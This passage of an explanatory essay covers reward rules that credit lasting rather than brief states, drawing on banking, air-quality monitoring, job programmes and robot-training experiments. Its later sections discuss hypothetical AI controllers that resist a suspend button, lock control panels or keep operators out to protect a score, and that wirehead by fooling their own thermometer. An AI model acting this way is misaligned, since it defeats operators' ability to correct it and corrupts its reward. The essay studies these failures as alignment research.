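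Three industry bodies that represent banks and other financial firms, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, disputed even that half. In a joint reply, they wrote that the proposal lacked robust evidence of window-dressing and objected, among other things, that the study used quarterly data. They have an obvious interest in the outcome, but this objection has some merit. With four readings a year, a researcher can see that a bank was smaller on 31 December, but not whether it had been shrinking for two days or two months.

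The Committee proposed replacing the year-end values with an average over the reporting year. The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB “Window Dressing”* (2024) reports that the Committee preferred to calculate this average from daily figures. A bank that shrinks by 20% for the last five days of the year lowers its year-end figure by 20%, but its daily average by only about 0.3%.

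The reform took more than two and a half years. The Basel Committee (2024) discussed the responses that November, and on 16 October 2026 it published final amendments against window-dressing and a new consultation on how it scores banks more generally. The amendments are too recent for data on how banks have reacted. Once data exist, the reform should be judged by whether the year-end dip gets smaller. A change in scores would not be enough evidence, because averaging would raise the score of a bank that still shrinks each December.

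### Air on the days without a reading

Averages are no protection if everyone knows which days the readings are taken on. Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for air pollutants and uses thousands of monitors, run with state and local agencies, to check whether the limits are met. Some monitors operate every day, but others follow a fixed schedule, often once every six days.

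Between 30% and 50% of the air monitoring stations reported only once every six days. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data, which do not depend on the monitors, and found that air quality in the monitored areas was significantly worse on the days when the monitors were off. Law in Action's *When the Cat’s Away the Mice Pollute* reports that the air was 1.6% cleaner on monitored days.

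The schedule makes this a good natural experiment. A monitor that runs on a Monday runs next on a Sunday, then a Saturday, then a Friday, and covers every day of the week once in six weeks. Weekday traffic and Sunday factory closures therefore can't explain the difference, and neither can the weather, which has no six-day cycle.

A gap of 1.6% is small. If pollution is 10 units on monitored days and 10.16 on the others, the true average is 10.13, so the official figure is about 1.3% too low. That matters mainly in places close to the legal limit, because the penalties for exceeding it are severe. Factories in a county over the limit have to install costly clean technology.

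These are also the places where one would expect somebody to manage the readings. Zou found that the effect comes from short-term reductions on monitored days, especially in high-pollution periods when a city risks breaking the rules. The national average hides large differences between counties. A summary by the American Economic Association describes the tenth of counties with the largest gaps as "hotspots", which tend to have high aerosol levels and are closely associated with wood products and mining.

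It is less certain who reduces the pollution. Cities issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which Zou interprets as a sign that local governments help coordinate the reductions. But a warning is a public request, and the data do not show which factories or drivers responded. The link with wood products and mining suggests that industry plays a part, but it does not show that any particular plant changed its hours.

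The predictable schedules continued after the study, and in September 2025 the EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) still described sites that operate once every three, six or 12 days. Running every monitor daily would end the scheduled gaps, but local governments operate the monitors and could still switch them off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) developed a test of whether monitors tend to shut down when the local government expects bad air.

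### Sales before the books close

Companies create the same incentive for their own staff when they pay a bonus for reaching a yearly sales quota. Suppose a saleswoman gets the bonus if she sells 100 machines by the end of the fiscal year. With 97 sold and a week to go, she has good reason to offer a customer a discount for ordering now instead of next month. With 60 sold she can't reach the quota, and with 110 she already has, so in both cases she would do better to delay any new order until next year's count begins. The JTPA centres faced the same choice with their idle cases.

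In 1998, the economist Paul Oyer looked for evidence of this in the sales of manufacturing firms. Sales also rise and fall with the seasons, but firms end their fiscal years in different months, so he could separate the two patterns. After accounting for the seasons, he found that sales were higher at the end of the fiscal year than in the middle, and lower at the beginning. Prices also moved with the fiscal year, and the strength of the effect varied between industries in ways that fit the explanation.

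The dip in sales after the year-end may mean that a salesperson moved an order from January to December, or that they worked hard in December and eased off in January. Sales figures cannot fully distinguish the two. The difference matters to the company because an order brought forward by a month adds no revenue in the long run and may cost a discount, while a burst of effort can bring in customers who would not otherwise have bought. Oyer's evidence supports the broader claim that staff focus on the fiscal year, in part by bringing orders forward.

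### Paying for jobs that last

The United Kingdom's Work Programme (2011 to 2017) went further than the follow-up under JTPA, because it paid directly for how long people stayed in work. The government hired companies, charities and public bodies to help unemployed people into work. According to FE News, these providers could design their own services and were paid mainly for getting people into jobs and keeping them there. They received the main payment only once a job had lasted 13 or 26 weeks, and then "sustainment payments" if the person stayed in work.

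The providers also had less control over dates than the American centres had. Each participant could get up to 104 weeks of support, counted from the day of referral. Under UK government guidance, providers could claim for any job that began within those two years, even if the job reached the required length after they ended. A provider therefore gained nothing by choosing when to close a case.

Nearly 2 million people took part at a cost of £2.9 billion, and the programme recorded 630,000 jobs that lasted 13 or 26 weeks. That is roughly one job for every three participants, at about £4,600 per job. But many of these people would have found work anyway, and providers were paid for participants who stayed in work long enough, whether or not the provider had helped them.

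A 2020 government impact assessment tried to estimate that contribution for the largest group of participants, people aged 25 and over who had been claiming unemployment benefits for a year. The evaluators used propensity score matching, which pairs each participant with a similar non-participant and compares their outcomes. The Cabinet Office's *The work programme*, a summary of the assessment, reports that participants had more employment and spent less time on benefits. The programme's gains exceeded its costs for participants, the public purse and society.

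Matching can account only for differences that appear in the records. Courty and Marschke note that in similar studies of American training, two people may look alike on paper but differ in motivation. The assessment also compares the programme with no programme. It doesn't compare payment for 26 weeks in work with payment for the first day in work, so it can't show whether the payment rule caused the gains or the same services would have achieved them under any contract.

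The National Audit Office's *The Work Programme* (2014) comes a little closer, because it compares the programme with earlier welfare-to-work schemes. It estimated that the programme would save £41 million over its life compared with what the earlier schemes would have cost for similar performance. That is about 1.5% of the £2.8 billion forecast for total payments to the main contractors. On this evidence, the new contracts were slightly better value but did not transform results.

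Paying for months of work also requires evidence that the job continued, while paying on the first day requires only one piece of evidence per person. By March 2014 the government had made an estimated £11 million in sustainment payments for jobs that it could not confirm.

A longer holding period does not stop a provider from concentrating on the easiest clients, and may encourage it. Suppose that a day of an adviser's time raises one client's chance of a lasting job from 60% to 70%, and another's from 5% to 8%. If both jobs pay the provider £4,000, the day earns it an average of £400 with the first client and £120 with the second. The government would have to pay more than three times as much for the second client to make them equally attractive. The Work Programme sorted participants into payment groups, which allowed different prices, but people within a group also differed a great deal.

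The 2020 assessment found that the programme worked less well for some groups than for others. This could be because providers neglected difficult clients, or because some people were harder to help even though providers tried equally hard with everyone.

Koning and Heinrich (2013) measured selection directly in Dutch welfare-to-work contracts. The contracts moved gradually from partial to full payment by results, so they could compare changes over time between groups of contracts. They found that providers favoured easier clients and gamed the contracts in other ways, but that this had little effect on the overall results. Among people who were easier to employ, full payment by results seems to have increased the number who found jobs, but not how long the jobs lasted.

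That last finding is a reason to be cautious about what stronger incentives can achieve. Providers can influence whether someone applies for a job and gets it. Whether the job still exists six months later depends more on the employer and the worker, and paying the provider more does not change that.

### A gamed target that saved lives

Evidence of gaming does not show that a target does harm overall. In 2004 the English health service began to require that 98% (later 95%) of emergency patients go home, move to a ward or transfer to another hospital within four hours of arriving at the emergency department. NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* explains that hospital managers who did badly risked losing their jobs.

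Critics of English health targets in those years spoke of "hitting the target and missing the point". The four-hour target seems likely to cause this, because a doctor whose patient has waited three hours and fifty minutes can meet it by admitting the patient to a ward, whether or not the patient needs a bed.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) measured the effects of the four-hour target using a method called "bunching". Without a target, the number of patients who leave should change smoothly from one ten-minute interval to the next, so a spike just before four hours shows how many patients the target affected and by how much. Affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the department. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, so the target distorted medical decisions, but mortality fell by 14%.

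The extra admissions could have saved these lives, in which case the gaming itself would have helped patients. To investigate, Gruber and colleagues compared patients with different diagnoses, and periods when the wards were more or less full, since a full hospital can't easily meet the target by admitting people. Deaths fell most where waiting times fell most, but did not fall more where admissions rose more. In a VoxEU article, they write that this comparison is not causal but strongly suggests that the shorter waits made the difference.

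Two differences between the four-hour target and a bank's year-end figures probably matter here. The clock runs separately for every patient, so a hospital has no single day to prepare for. Once a patient has left within four hours, that result can't be undone later. Staff could meet the target wastefully, by admitting someone unnecessarily, but that patient would still have waited less. A bank that shrinks only for the last week of December would be no less dangerous if it failed in June.

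## Rules that credit only a lasting state

The Basel Committee replaced a year-end measurement with an average over the year, and the US Department of Labor moved its check on trainees' jobs to 13 weeks after their cases closed. The designer of an AI objective can use either fix, or at least five others. Each prevents some way of earning credit for reaching the target only briefly, but leaves another way open.

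The table applies these rules to the first ten steps of the three cold-store traces. The store is cold once in A, stays cold from step 6 on in B, and alternates between cold and not cold in C. Rules that need a window use steps 6 to 10.

| Rule | Credit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First arrival, for comparison | 1 at the first cold step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dwell time | 1 after three cold steps in a row | 0 | 1 | 0 |
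| Average | share of cold steps in the window | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Worst moment | 1 if every step in the window is cold | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Staged payment | ½ on first arrival, ½ if the store is cold four steps later | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Random check | 1 if the store is cold at a random step of the window (expected value) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Two thresholds, warm steps at 7 degrees | share of steps in the window that count as cold | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
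| Two thresholds, warm steps at 5.5 degrees | the same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Episode ends on arrival | −1 for each warm step before arrival | −2 | −5 | −1 |
| Episode runs on | −1 for each warm step | −9 | −5 | −5 |

With two thresholds, the store starts to count as cold when its temperature falls below 4 degrees and stops when it rises above 6. The store is at 3 degrees during the cold steps.

### A minimum dwell time

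A dwell rule gives credit once the target condition p has held for d consecutive steps. The formula is F(G[d] p), where G[d] p means that p holds at the current step and the next d − 1 steps.

Requiring five consecutive steps in the target nearly eliminates success by chance. Suppose again that noise puts a system in the target with probability 0.1, independently at each step, for 50 steps. A run of five can begin at step 1, with probability 0.1⁵, or at any of steps 2 to 46 right after a miss, with probability 0.9 × 0.1⁵ each. The total probability is about 0.04%, compared with 99.5% for at least one hit.

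But if the noise changes only every fifth step, one lucky draw fills the whole window, and the chance rises to 65%. A dwell time of ten steps would need two lucky draws in a row, which has a probability of about 8%. So the dwell time d has to be much longer than the time the system takes to drift in and out by itself.

The agent may still stop keeping the store cold after the five steps, because if it gets the credit at the fifth cold step, it has nothing more to earn at the sixth. Giving the credit again for every new run of five cold steps would be worse, because the agent would have to let the store warm up before it could start another run.

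To let go at the right moment, the agent has to know how long it has held the state. Chen, Cousineau and colleagues (2024), in *Vegetable Peeling*, faced this problem when they trained a robot hand to turn a vegetable and then hold it still for a peeler. Because delays and noise can make such a policy oscillate around the target angle, they counted a turn as successful only if the vegetable stayed within 0.2 radians of the target, with every fingertip touching it, for eight steps in a row, or two thirds of a second.

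Under this rule, the hand and vegetable can be in the same position at the first step of a hold and at the last, so their position alone doesn't show which step it is. Chen and colleagues added a counter to the policy's observations to make learning easier. The counter also gives the policy the information it would need to release the vegetable on time.

The final controller learned by imitating the first one and had a stop signal instead of the counter. It kept a firm grip in 90% of 80 tests in which a person lifted the hand and vegetable for three seconds. But the original reward also gave credit at every step for being close to the target angle, so the dwell rule was not the only incentive to hold on.

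### Dwell times in trained robots

Few experiments compare these rules in trained agents. The most direct comparison, in *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026), varies only the dwell time, k. In episodes of 1,000 steps, simulated robots learn to reach a goal region as soon as possible, and an arrival counts only if the robot stays for k steps. With k = 1, this is the first-arrival rule.

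With k = 1 and the largest network, a humanoid robot reached the goal in 100% of episodes but spent almost no time there. It lunged at the target at full speed and fell over. A robot arm that had to push a cube to a mark succeeded in about 90% of episodes, but it hit the cube so hard that the cube slid past the mark and spent almost no time there. Under this rule, larger networks raised the success rates but not the time spent at the goal.

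With k = 32, the humanoid slowed down before the target and spent nearly 600 of the 1,000 steps there. With k = 20, the arm kept the cube on its mark for about 800 steps. A four-legged robot did well even with k = 1, the first-arrival rule, because it could easily recover. It overshot slightly, turned round and still spent over 800 steps at the goal.

Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues also measured how likely a robot was to be outside the goal at each step after it completed the required stay. They called the highest of these values the exit probability. With k = 1, it was close to 1 for both the arm and the humanoid. For the arm, it fell to about 0.30 with k = 4 and almost 0 with k = 32. For the humanoid, it stayed near 1 up to k = 8 and was still 0.43 with k = 32. A cube at rest stays where it is, but a humanoid has to keep balancing, so the same dwell time is much weaker evidence that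 the humanoid will stay.

They prove that the expected time at the goal is at least

(1 − exit probability) × (expected number of steps left after arrival).

If the humanoid took 150 steps to arrive, an exit probability of 0.43 would guarantee about 485 steps at the goal. In the tests, this bound was close to the time the robots spent there.

A 32-step requirement produces stays of several hundred steps, probably because these policies take only the current state and the goal as input and have no step counter. At every step, the robot acts as if the whole required stay still lay ahead. An agent with a memory might well learn to leave after the required 32 steps.

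The experiment also indirectly compares dwell times with rewarding time in the state. Contrastive learning, an established method whose objective favours time at the goal, did clearly worse in 7 of 12 environments, even though its networks were twice as deep. The two methods differ in much more than the rule, so this is weak evidence for dwell times over rewarding time in the state. There seem to be no comparable experiments for the other rules in the table.

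More researchers use dwell times to evaluate robots than to train them. Wang (2026), in *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory*, tested policies for two arms that hand over a cube. Under a "strict" criterion, the robot had to hold the cube for 25 consecutive steps (half a second) after its first success. This lowered the success rate from 79.5% to 69.1% for Wang's policy and from 78.8% to 70.2% for a rival, Diffusion Policy. Their ranking reversed, though they were less than a percentage point apart under either criterion.

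A dwell time can also end with an event instead of after a fixed number of steps. In *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026), a robot that pulls a mug into a six-inch square succeeds only if the mug is still inside after all motion has stopped. This works for objects that stay put once at rest. For a service that can fail again at any time, SRE-Marathon requires the symptom to remain absent for as long as the fault would have been active.

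### Averages over a window

A rule that uses an average allows short lapses. If the store must be cold for 90% of a 50-step window, crossing the threshold for one step adds only 2 percentage points, and one false reading changes the average by no more than that. But the agent can also leave the store warm for any five steps it chooses.

Averaging the temperature itself is easier to exploit. A controller could keep the store at 1 degree for half the night and at 8 degrees for the other half. The average of 4.5 degrees meets the target of 5, but the food may spoil. Averaging the yes-or-no condition would prevent this, because a time step at 1 degree would count no more than one at 4.9 degrees.

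Companies use averages in share awards because a share price can jump for a day. Tesla's shareholders approved an award for its chief executive, Elon Musk, in November 2025, according to the company's *Form 8-K* (2025). R&D World reports that the award has 12 parts. Each part requires Tesla to meet an operational goal, such as delivering 20 million vehicles in total, and to reach a market value target. These targets rise from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion, and Tesla's value has to reach each one on both a 30-day average and a six-month average.

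Suppose the value is $1.9 trillion and the step is $2 trillion. A one-day spike would have to reach $4.9 trillion to raise the 30-day average to $2 trillion, and almost $20 trillion to do the same for a 180-day average.

The 30-day average stops the six-month average from giving credit after the state has gone. If three months at $1.2 trillion are followed by three at $2.6 trillion and then a fall to $1.6 trillion, the six-month average is only $1.9 trillion when the boom ends. Two months later it has risen to $2.03 trillion, because two of the three months at $1.2 trillion have dropped out of the window. By then the 30-day average is $1.6 trillion, which blocks the award.

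Neither average covers the period after both have reached the step, so a company that spent half a year above $2 trillion and then collapsed would still pass this part of the test.

### The worst moment in a window

A designer can keep a system from neglecting its goal after overshooting by scoring the window by its worst moment. In the example with half the night at 1 degree and half at 8 degrees, the worst margin is −3, however cold the store was earlier. Signal temporal logic gives this same score to G p, restricted to the window.

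A single faulty sensor reading can make a perfect window fail. If the sensor wrongly reports a warm store at one step in a thousand, about 26% of perfect 300-step windows fail. After a real failure early in the window, the agent loses no further credit by leaving the store warm for the rest of it, as long as it lets nothing worse happen.

Designers usually handle faulty readings by discarding a few of the worst. If the designer discards the three worst of the 300 readings, only about 0.03% of perfect windows fail. But the agent can then also have three real failures, however bad, and still get credit.

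The US limit for ozone, a pollutant in smog, works like this. EPA's *Air Plan Approval; Ohio; Redesignation of the Cleveland, OH Area to Attainment* (2026) explains the calculation for each monitor:

1. Average the ozone level over eight-hour periods and take the highest average of each day.
2. Take the fourth-highest of these daily values in each year.
3. Average the results for three years and cut off everything after the third decimal place.

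The three-year average of each year's fourth-highest daily maximum eight-hour ozone level must not exceed 0.070 parts per million at any monitor. Averaging over eight hours smooths out short peaks, using the fourth-highest value leaves out the three worst days of each year, and averaging over three years means a good summer can offset a bad one. For example, yearly values of 0.068, 0.073 and 0.071 average 0.0707, which is truncated to 0.070 and passes.

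Cleveland's figure for 2023 to 2025 was exactly 0.070. When a member of the public questioned whether that was good enough, EPA replied that the area only had to meet the limit, regardless of the margin. In a separate ruling, the agency had also agreed to exclude readings affected by wildfire smoke. Such exclusions are fair to a city that cannot control the smoke, but they make the result depend on someone's judgement about which bad days to exclude.

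### Late and staged payment

A designer can also delay the check. If it comes 50 steps after the agent reaches the target, an agent that has since left earns no reward unless it can return in time.

Waiting makes learning harder. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for 0.37 of its value. Other events during those 100 steps also affect the outcome. Suppose an outside event ruins any repair with probability 2% per step, and a weak repair also fails by itself with probability 10% per step:

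| Check after | Sound repair still works | Weak repair still works | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 98% | 88% | 10 points |
| 17 steps | 71% | 12% | 59 points |
| 100 steps | 13% | 0% | 13 points |

At first, waiting longer before giving the reward widens the gap in average reward between sound and faulty repairs. After about 17 steps the gap shrinks again, because outside events ruin most of the sound repairs too. After 100 steps, an agent that did everything right gets no reward in 87% of cases, and the reward carries little information about its work.

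A staged reward gives the agent some early feedback by granting part of the reward on arrival and the rest later, like the sustainment payments in the Work Programme. But the agent may collect the first part and leave. If holding the state reduces the agent's reward by 0.01 per step and the second part is worth 0.5, staying for the second part is worthwhile only if it arrives in fewer than 50 steps.

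If each later check looks at a single moment, the agent also doesn't have to stay in the goal state between checks. In the table, trace C earns the full reward because it is cold at step 2 and again at step 6. If the second check came three steps after arrival instead of four, C would earn only half.

### Checks at random times

An agent cannot prepare for a particular moment if it does not know which one counts. Suppose an inspector reads the temperature at one random step out of N and pays a prize W if the store is cold. Keeping it cold costs the agent c per step. If the agent does so for m steps, the check falls on one of them with probability m/N, so the agent's expected gain is

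m × W/N − m × c = m(W/N − c).

Each cold step adds the same amount, which is positive if W exceeds cN. In that case the agent keeps the store cold throughout. If W is lower, the agent never cools it. With N = 100 and c = 1, the agent keeps the store cold for 100 steps when the prize is 110 and for none when it is 90. If the agent knew the date, it would keep the store cold for exactly one step for a prize of 90.

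The prize has to cover the cost of holding the state all the time, so random checks reduce the amount of measurement but not the payment required. Random checks also have the same expected payment as averaging over the window, which is why the two rules have the same values in the table.

This all-or-nothing result depends on every step costing the same. Suppose cooling costs 1 per step for half of the 100 steps and 3 per step for the other half, during the heat of the day. With a prize of 250, each cold step adds 2.5 to the expected payment, so the agent cools the store only during the cheap half. The inspector can prevent this by making five independent random checks and paying only if the store passes all of them. Cooling only during the cheap half then passes with probability 1/32, for an expected payment of about 8 at a cost of 50. Cooling throughout costs 200 and earns the full 250.

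The agent must also not notice the check, or it will stop keeping the store cold afterwards. An agent that would notice a check also knows when none has happened yet, and a check then becomes more likely at each remaining step. With N = 100, c = 1 and W = 60, such an agent leaves the store warm for the first 40 steps and then keeps it cold until the inspector comes. A constant probability of a check at every step, regardless of when the last one took place, would avoid this pattern.

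*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies when such randomness is worthwhile, using an economic model of a regulator who pays to inspect a firm's quality. In the model, reviews at fixed intervals are best if the regulator mainly wants information, while random checks at a constant rate are best if the regulator mainly wants to motivate the firm to maintain quality.

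*Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) describes an exception. In the model, the firm must maintain compliance and report its own lapses. Inspections at predictable times then achieve the maximum compliance, and the inspector suspends them while the firm admits it is out of compliance. So the case for random checks is strongest when the inspector can't rely on the agent's own reports.

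### Two thresholds

All of these rules work poorly when a quantity stays close to its limit. If a store is at exactly 5 degrees and the thermometer has random errors, about half of the readings fall below 5. In 100 steps, the readings enter the cold state about 25 times, although the store's temperature has not changed. A dwell rule that requires a long run of cold readings would almost never be satisfied, and an entry bonus would be awarded about 25 times.

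*Dynamical Priors as a Training Objective in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a test environment with this problem. A signal jitters around a threshold for a long time before crossing it for good, so an agent that reacts to every crossing would keep switching back and forth.

Hysteresis means using a strict threshold to enter a state and a looser one to remain in it. Suppose the store starts to count as cold below 4 degrees and stops only above 6. If the errors have a standard deviation of half a degree, a reading has to be off by two standard deviations to change the record, which cuts the number of false entries from about 25 to about one.

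The agent can exploit the looser threshold by cooling the store to 3.9 degrees once and then letting it sit at 5.9. In the table, all three traces get full credit if their warm steps are at 5.5 degrees, including A, which cooled the store properly only once. The designer should therefore set the looser threshold at a temperature that would be acceptable permanently. Hysteresis also doesn't stop the agent from collecting bonuses by repeatedly letting the store warm and cooling it again, though each bonus then requires a larger temperature swing.

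### Letting the episode run on

With a penalty of 1 for each warm step, which trace scores best depends on when the episode ends. If it ends on arrival, C scores −1, A −2 and B −5, so the agent does best by getting cold as fast as it can, however briefly. If it runs to step 10, A falls to −9, and B and C tie at −5. Extending the episode changes the ranking only because the penalty continues after arrival.

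*AnyBody* (Parakh, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for robots of many different shapes, uses both kinds of ending. In the reaching task, the episode continues for a fixed time after the arm reaches the point, so that the arm learns to stay there and not just touch it. In the block-pushing task, the episode ends on success.

With the longer episodes, Parakh and colleagues found that rewards rose sharply once an arm had learned to stay at its goal. This change of scale destabilised the part of the program that predicts future reward, so they compressed large values with a function similar to a logarithm.

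An agent that can tell when the episode will end may still stop maintaining the goal state just before the last step if stopping saves more than the remaining penalty. The designer can hide the end by stopping each episode at a random step. Continuing the episode after the agent reaches the goal also uses computing time on steps where a successful agent has little left to learn, though this matters less if staying in the goal state is the difficult part.

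### Ten years of clean air

The Clean Air Act combines several of these rules. A state can ask EPA to change the legal status of an area that has violated the ozone limit once the area's three-year figure meets the limit. Under the U.S. Code's *Maintenance plans* section, the state must also submit a plan for keeping the area's air within the limit for at least ten years after the change. Eight years after the change, it must submit another plan, covering the ten years that follow the first ten-year period.

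The state can't measure air quality over the next ten years, so it has to rely on forecasts of emissions. EPA's *Air Plan Approval; Ohio; Second Maintenance Plan for 2008 Ozone NAAQS* (2026) approved second maintenance plans for Columbus, Cleveland and Cincinnati under an older ozone standard. Ohio showed that the emissions that form ozone would stay at or below their level in a year when the air met the standard. In the Columbus area, it expects emissions of nitrogen oxides to fall from 67 tons a day in 2016 to 26 in 2036. Because such forecasts can be wrong, a plan also has to provide for continued monitoring, a way to verify that the air still meets the standard, and measures to take if it doesn't.

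Cleveland's new status under the 2015 standard took effect in June 2026, with a plan that runs to 2038. The state was relieved of some planning duties immediately, so the reward was not delayed. If the air violates the limit again, the plan requires Ohio to bring in further controls, and EPA decides case by case whether the area loses its status or needs a new plan. Getting the status is therefore harder than keeping it, as it would be with two thresholds, although the limit is 0.070 in both directions. In BDI terms, the plan is a reactive maintenance goal whose recovery measures the state has to prepare before the first failure.

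## How maintenance goals go wrong

The rules in the previous section give an agent a reason to hold a state, but they don't limit how the agent does so. They also credit whatever the evaluator measures, which may not be the state that people care about.

### A goal that is never finished

Once a controller with an achievement goal has cooled the store, it has nothing left to do. A controller with a maintenance goal has to keep the store cold and can fail at any later step, so it benefits from anything that makes failure less likely, such as a spare compressor, a private generator or a lock on the control panel. It also benefits from staying switched on, because it can't cool anything when off.

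*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls the general version of this argument the instrumental convergence thesis. Agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

A maintenance goal makes these reasons strong because small risks add up. If the store has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step, it has only a 37% chance of staying cold for 1,000 steps. Reducing the risk to 0.01% per step raises this to 90%. With no end date, any constant risk eventually leads to failure, so the agent always gains by reducing it further. Discounting weakens this incentive. If a failure is permanent and each cold step gives a reward of 1, the same reduction in risk raises the expected total by about 9% with γ = 0.99, but by less than 1% with γ = 0.9.

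Achievement goals can also go wrong. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) uses the scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom runs a program that picks the actions with the highest expected score, and the score depends only on whether the cauldron is full. Extra buckets earn no points once the cauldron is full, but if the broom is only 99.9% sure that it is, fetching more water can still raise the expected score, in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim. The score also leaves out everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor.

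*Superintelligence 12*, a discussion of a chapter of Bostrom's book, describes his example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. The agent always does better by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping.

An agent checks endlessly only if it maximises the probability that the condition is really true. A BDI agent doesn't, because it drops an achievement goal as soon as it believes the goal is met. The broom also has less to gain from further effort, at most 0.1 percentage points, while the controller in the example above gained more than 50. Even a small penalty for using water would stop the broom, but a penalty for using electricity might not stop the controller from building a generator.

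Soares also considers a button that suspends the broom. If the broom can predict that suspension will lower its expected score, it has an incentive to prevent it. The designer could change the score so that, after someone presses the button, it depends on whether the broom is suspended instead of on the cauldron. But then the broom has an incentive to cause or prevent a press, depending on which score is easier to earn.

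Another option is to balance the two scores so that the broom expects to do equally well under either. The broom then has no reason to tamper with the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working, and it would accept a software update that removed the button. Soares wanted a design that lets people switch the score, gives the system no incentive to control the switch, and gives it an incentive to avoid breaking the switch by accident. In 2017 Soares knew of no design that met all three conditions.

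*The Resource Frame* objects that such fears rest on features of evolved creatures, and that different pressures shape AI systems. This is a good answer to the idea that intelligent machines will naturally want to survive, but Soares rejects that idea too. The broom protects itself only because its program searches widely for actions that raise its score. An ordinary thermostat also has a maintenance goal, but it doesn't search for plans, so it never resists anybody. The argument therefore applies to AI systems to the extent that they plan far ahead, have many possible actions and maximise a score.

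### Bounded tasks, deadlines and "enough"

The usual response to these problems is to limit the goal. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) contrasts an AI that carries out short-term goals set by its users with one that pursues its own open-ended plans, and suggests that the first might be safer. A maintenance goal with an end time, such as "keep the store cold until Monday at 8", suits the first type of AI.

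The deadline leaves the controller no reason to protect the store, or itself, after Monday. It also rules out endless checking, because nothing the controller does on Tuesday can change whether the store was cold on Sunday. But until the deadline, the controller still gains from every reduction in risk, so it might lock the control panel over the weekend.

A third limit is to ask for a good enough result instead of the best possible one. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes an AI that paints one car pink on request and then stops, without trying to make tiny improvements to its score. For the cold store, the designer could count any policy as fully successful if it has at least a 95% chance of keeping the store cold for 1,000 steps. The risk of failure must then be at most about 0.005% per step, and the controller gains nothing by reducing it further.

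A threshold allows the agent to stop but doesn't require it to. The plan with the private generator also meets the threshold, so the designer needs a further rule that favours the plan with the least effort or the fewest side effects. Soares adds that a limited top-level goal isn't enough if some part of the system is still maximising something, such as the efficiency of its memory use.

### Homeostatic objectives

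Homeostasis is the process by which animals keep quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar within narrow bounds. A homeostatic objective similarly penalises an artificial agent when a quantity is too low or too high, so the agent has no reason to keep increasing it.

The theory comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They define the drive D as the distance between the animal's internal state and its ideal state, the setpoint. The reward at each step is the reduction in drive, Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁. Over an endless trace with γ below 1 and a bounded drive, the discounted total is

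(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent can't change D₀, so it maximises the total reward by minimising the discounted sum of its later deviations. Under this definition, seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same objective. (Potential-based shaping, by contrast, also discounts the second term in each bracket, so the deviations cancel out.)

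The result depends on discounting. With γ = 1, the total over T steps is D₀ − D_T, which depends only on the first and last states. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to an hour's walk on a hill between two fixed points, where height stands for the drive. If all parts of the walk count equally, climbs and descents cancel, so the route doesn't matter. If earlier parts count more, as they do with discounting, the best route goes straight down and stays at the bottom for as long as possible.

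Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, proposes homeostatic objectives as a safety measure. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* traces the idea to blog posts from 2017 and 2018. Pihlakas argues that an agent with a bounded objective has less to gain from extreme actions. An agent with several such objectives also has to balance them, since too much food doesn't make up for too little water.

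Squaring the deviations is one way to achieve this balance. If two quantities are each 2 units off, the squares add up to 8. If one is on target and the other is 4 units off, the squares add up to 16. Adding the plain deviations would give 4 in both cases, so the agent could neglect one quantity entirely.

Keeping a quantity within a band limits how far the agent pushes it, but not how long the agent protects it. Homeostatic objectives therefore do more to address the worry about ever more paperclips than the worry about a goal that is never finished. Some versions have the agent maintain its own condition. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) describes agents with a "vulnerable" body, which becomes harder to look after as it deteriorates. Such an agent has a direct reason to protect itself, so a designer worried about the suspend button would still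 need a deadline or a threshold.

### Preventing changes that people want

The operator of a cold store may open the door to bring in food, switch the cooling off to defrost the store, or raise the limit to 8 degrees. If the controller's score depends only on staying below 5 degrees, each of these actions lowers the score. A controller that could lock the door would score higher by doing so.

The agent that put a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt is a small example of this fault, because it undid the change its designers had rewarded.

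Pihlakas uses terms from control theory to distinguish two abilities that an agent needs here. It has to tolerate changes to the setpoint, such as a new limit of 8 degrees, and changes to the measured value, such as a rise in temperature from warm air coming through the open door. Pihlakas lists both among the themes for future benchmarks, so there is much less experimental evidence for this fault than for the others.

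One response is to write the permitted changes into the goal, as van Lamsweerde's Maintain goals do with a condition that releases the system. For example, the store must stay below 5 degrees unless the operator has opened the door. The designer then has to anticipate each welcome change. Scoring the exceptions also raises the same problem as the suspend button. If time steps when the store is warm and the door is open counted as cold, the controller could save electricity by getting people to leave the door open, and if they counted as warm, it would gain by keeping people out.

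### Holding the reading instead of the state

An agent rewarded for keeping a store cold could put the thermometer in a glass of ice water, so that it shows a low temperature however warm the store is. Interfering with its own reward in this way is called "wireheading". A single act of wireheading can earn the agent reward at every later step if the rule rewards time in the goal state, but only once if the rule rewards just the first arrival.

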